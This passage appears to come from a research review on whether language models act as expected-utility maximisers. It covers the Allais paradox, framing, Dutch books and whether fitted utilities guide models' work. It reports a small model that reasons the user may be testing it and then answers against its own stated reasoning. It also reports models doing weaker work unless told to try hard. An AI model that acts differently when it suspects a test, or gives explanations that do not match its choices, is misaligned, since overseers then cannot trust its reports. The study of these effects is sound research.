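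Random variation in choices makes the Allais evidence harder to interpret. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that this variation can produce the common ratio effect even in an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers $30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $45, and picks it 80 per cent of the time. Cutting both chances of winning to a quarter of their original values also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter. Under a standard model of noisy choice, the agent then picks the $30 gamble only about 59 per cent of the time. It will choose the certain $30 and then the $45 gamble, which is the Allais pattern, about 33 per cent of the time, and make the opposite pair of choices only 12 per cent of the time. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a few sampled answers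 can't show that a model violates independence.

### Answers learned from text

A model's training data may also include descriptions of the experiment. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this possibility for well-known problems, such as the one about a disease that threatens 600 people.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the sure option, whether a question was framed as gains or losses, when the question didn't name the framing effect. When the question did name it, the model chose the sure option 99 per cent of the time for gains and 38 per cent for losses. This gap was even larger in newly invented scenarios, so the model was not just repeating textbook figures. It may have applied descriptions of framing from its training data, or inferred what the experiment was testing. In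 either case, its answers to questions that name the effect are poor evidence of how it chooses otherwise.

Knowledge of a famous mistake could also make a model look more rational. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models made the well-known error of rating two events together as more probable than one of them alone in only 0 to 10 per cent of cases in English. They broke a less familiar rule, about how probabilities should change with the size of a dose, in 28 to 33 per cent of cases. The second rule may be harder to apply, but success on textbook problems doesn't guarantee success on others.

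A model's explanation also does not reliably match its choice. Tak and colleagues print a chain of thought in which a small model chooses between $20 and $30. The model writes that the user may be testing it and that it should answer "Indifferent" because it can't receive money, but then it answers "B", the $30. Models, like people, can accept an axiom and still violate it, so a model that can state the independence axiom still needs a separate test of its choices.

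### Sure losses

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested the stated probabilities of 15 models for the inconsistencies that Dutch book theorems describe. They asked about a stock's return the next day, putting each question in a separate session. In one case a model gave these answers:

P(small fall) = 0.4000

P(small rise) = 0.3833

P(small fall or small rise) = 0.8167

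The first two add up to only 0.7833. A trader who buys a bet on each at these prices and sells a bet on the third makes a profit whatever happens. With a third of a dollar staked on each bet, the profit is about 1.1 cents.

For each model, Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. This averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The more accurate forecasters also tended to be more consistent, which supports a link between capability and coherence. But guaranteed profits were larger when questions covered several stocks or days at once, and irrelevant details in the question could increase them tenfold. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found that GPT-5 almost always gave an event and its opposite probabilities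 that added up to one, though it made some errors about combined events.

A system that is consistent on simple questions may not be consistent on complicated ones. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) points out that probabilities, like preferences, can be too hard to make fully consistent, so any real agent can keep them consistent only up to some level of complexity.

### From answers to conduct

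The argument about AI risk applies only if a system's utilities guide what it does. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but they were still only answering questions about imaginary choices.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the utilities affect a model's work. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices correctly. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was part of a competition, and they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its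 entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others near the bottom.

Judges who couldn't see which outcome the models had been promised preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were told to try hard, judges preferred that work 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could have done better. The models' work also got worse when they were promised something plainly harmful, so they did respond to some outcomes.

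This result counts against treating the fitted utilities as motives. The models may care about doing each job well, and the list of outcomes may have left this out, but then we can't predict what the models will do from the utilities on the list.

Tests with repeated choices are closer to ordinary conduct. According to Outlook Respawn's *AI Chatbots Display Human Gambling Flaws*, Korean researchers gave four small models $100 to play a simulated slot machine that lost money on average. The models could stop at any time but repeatedly raised their bets. On another gambling task, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that several models matched or beat human players. Betting at bad odds does not by itself violate expected utility, since Friedman and Savage used the theory to explain why people buy lottery tickets. Both games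 are also far shorter and simpler than running a project for weeks.

### Does consistency grow with capability?

Mazeika and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that models follow the theory more closely as they become more capable. The more capable models they tested had fewer cycles in their preferences and treated lotteries more as the theory requires. The link between accuracy and consistency in forecasting also supports this trend. But *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) finds that more advanced models became more rational in questions about beliefs and more human-like in questions about preferences. Its evidence comes from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer reasoning models may respond differently to simple gambles.

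Even that change may come from a particular kind of training rather than from general capability. Ge and colleagues found that mathematical versions of small open models behaved more like the payoff maximiser than conversational versions of the same models. Buchanan and Foster trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to adopt two attitudes to risk chosen in advance, and its choices closely matched both. Developers can therefore make a weak model more consistent in a narrow task without making it generally more capable.

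To support the premise that more capable systems come closer to maximizing expected utility, researchers would have to compare successive models on unfamiliar gambles for which expected utility and its rivals predict different choices. They would have to fix the outcomes beforehand, leave the goal unstated, and check that wording and order don't explain the results. The argument about AI risk also requires that the utilities they find predict what the same systems do in long tasks. Existing studies support the premise for pairwise questionnaires and simple gambles about money. It is largely untested for Allais's problem and for long tasks, and no study includes the most capable models of late 2026.
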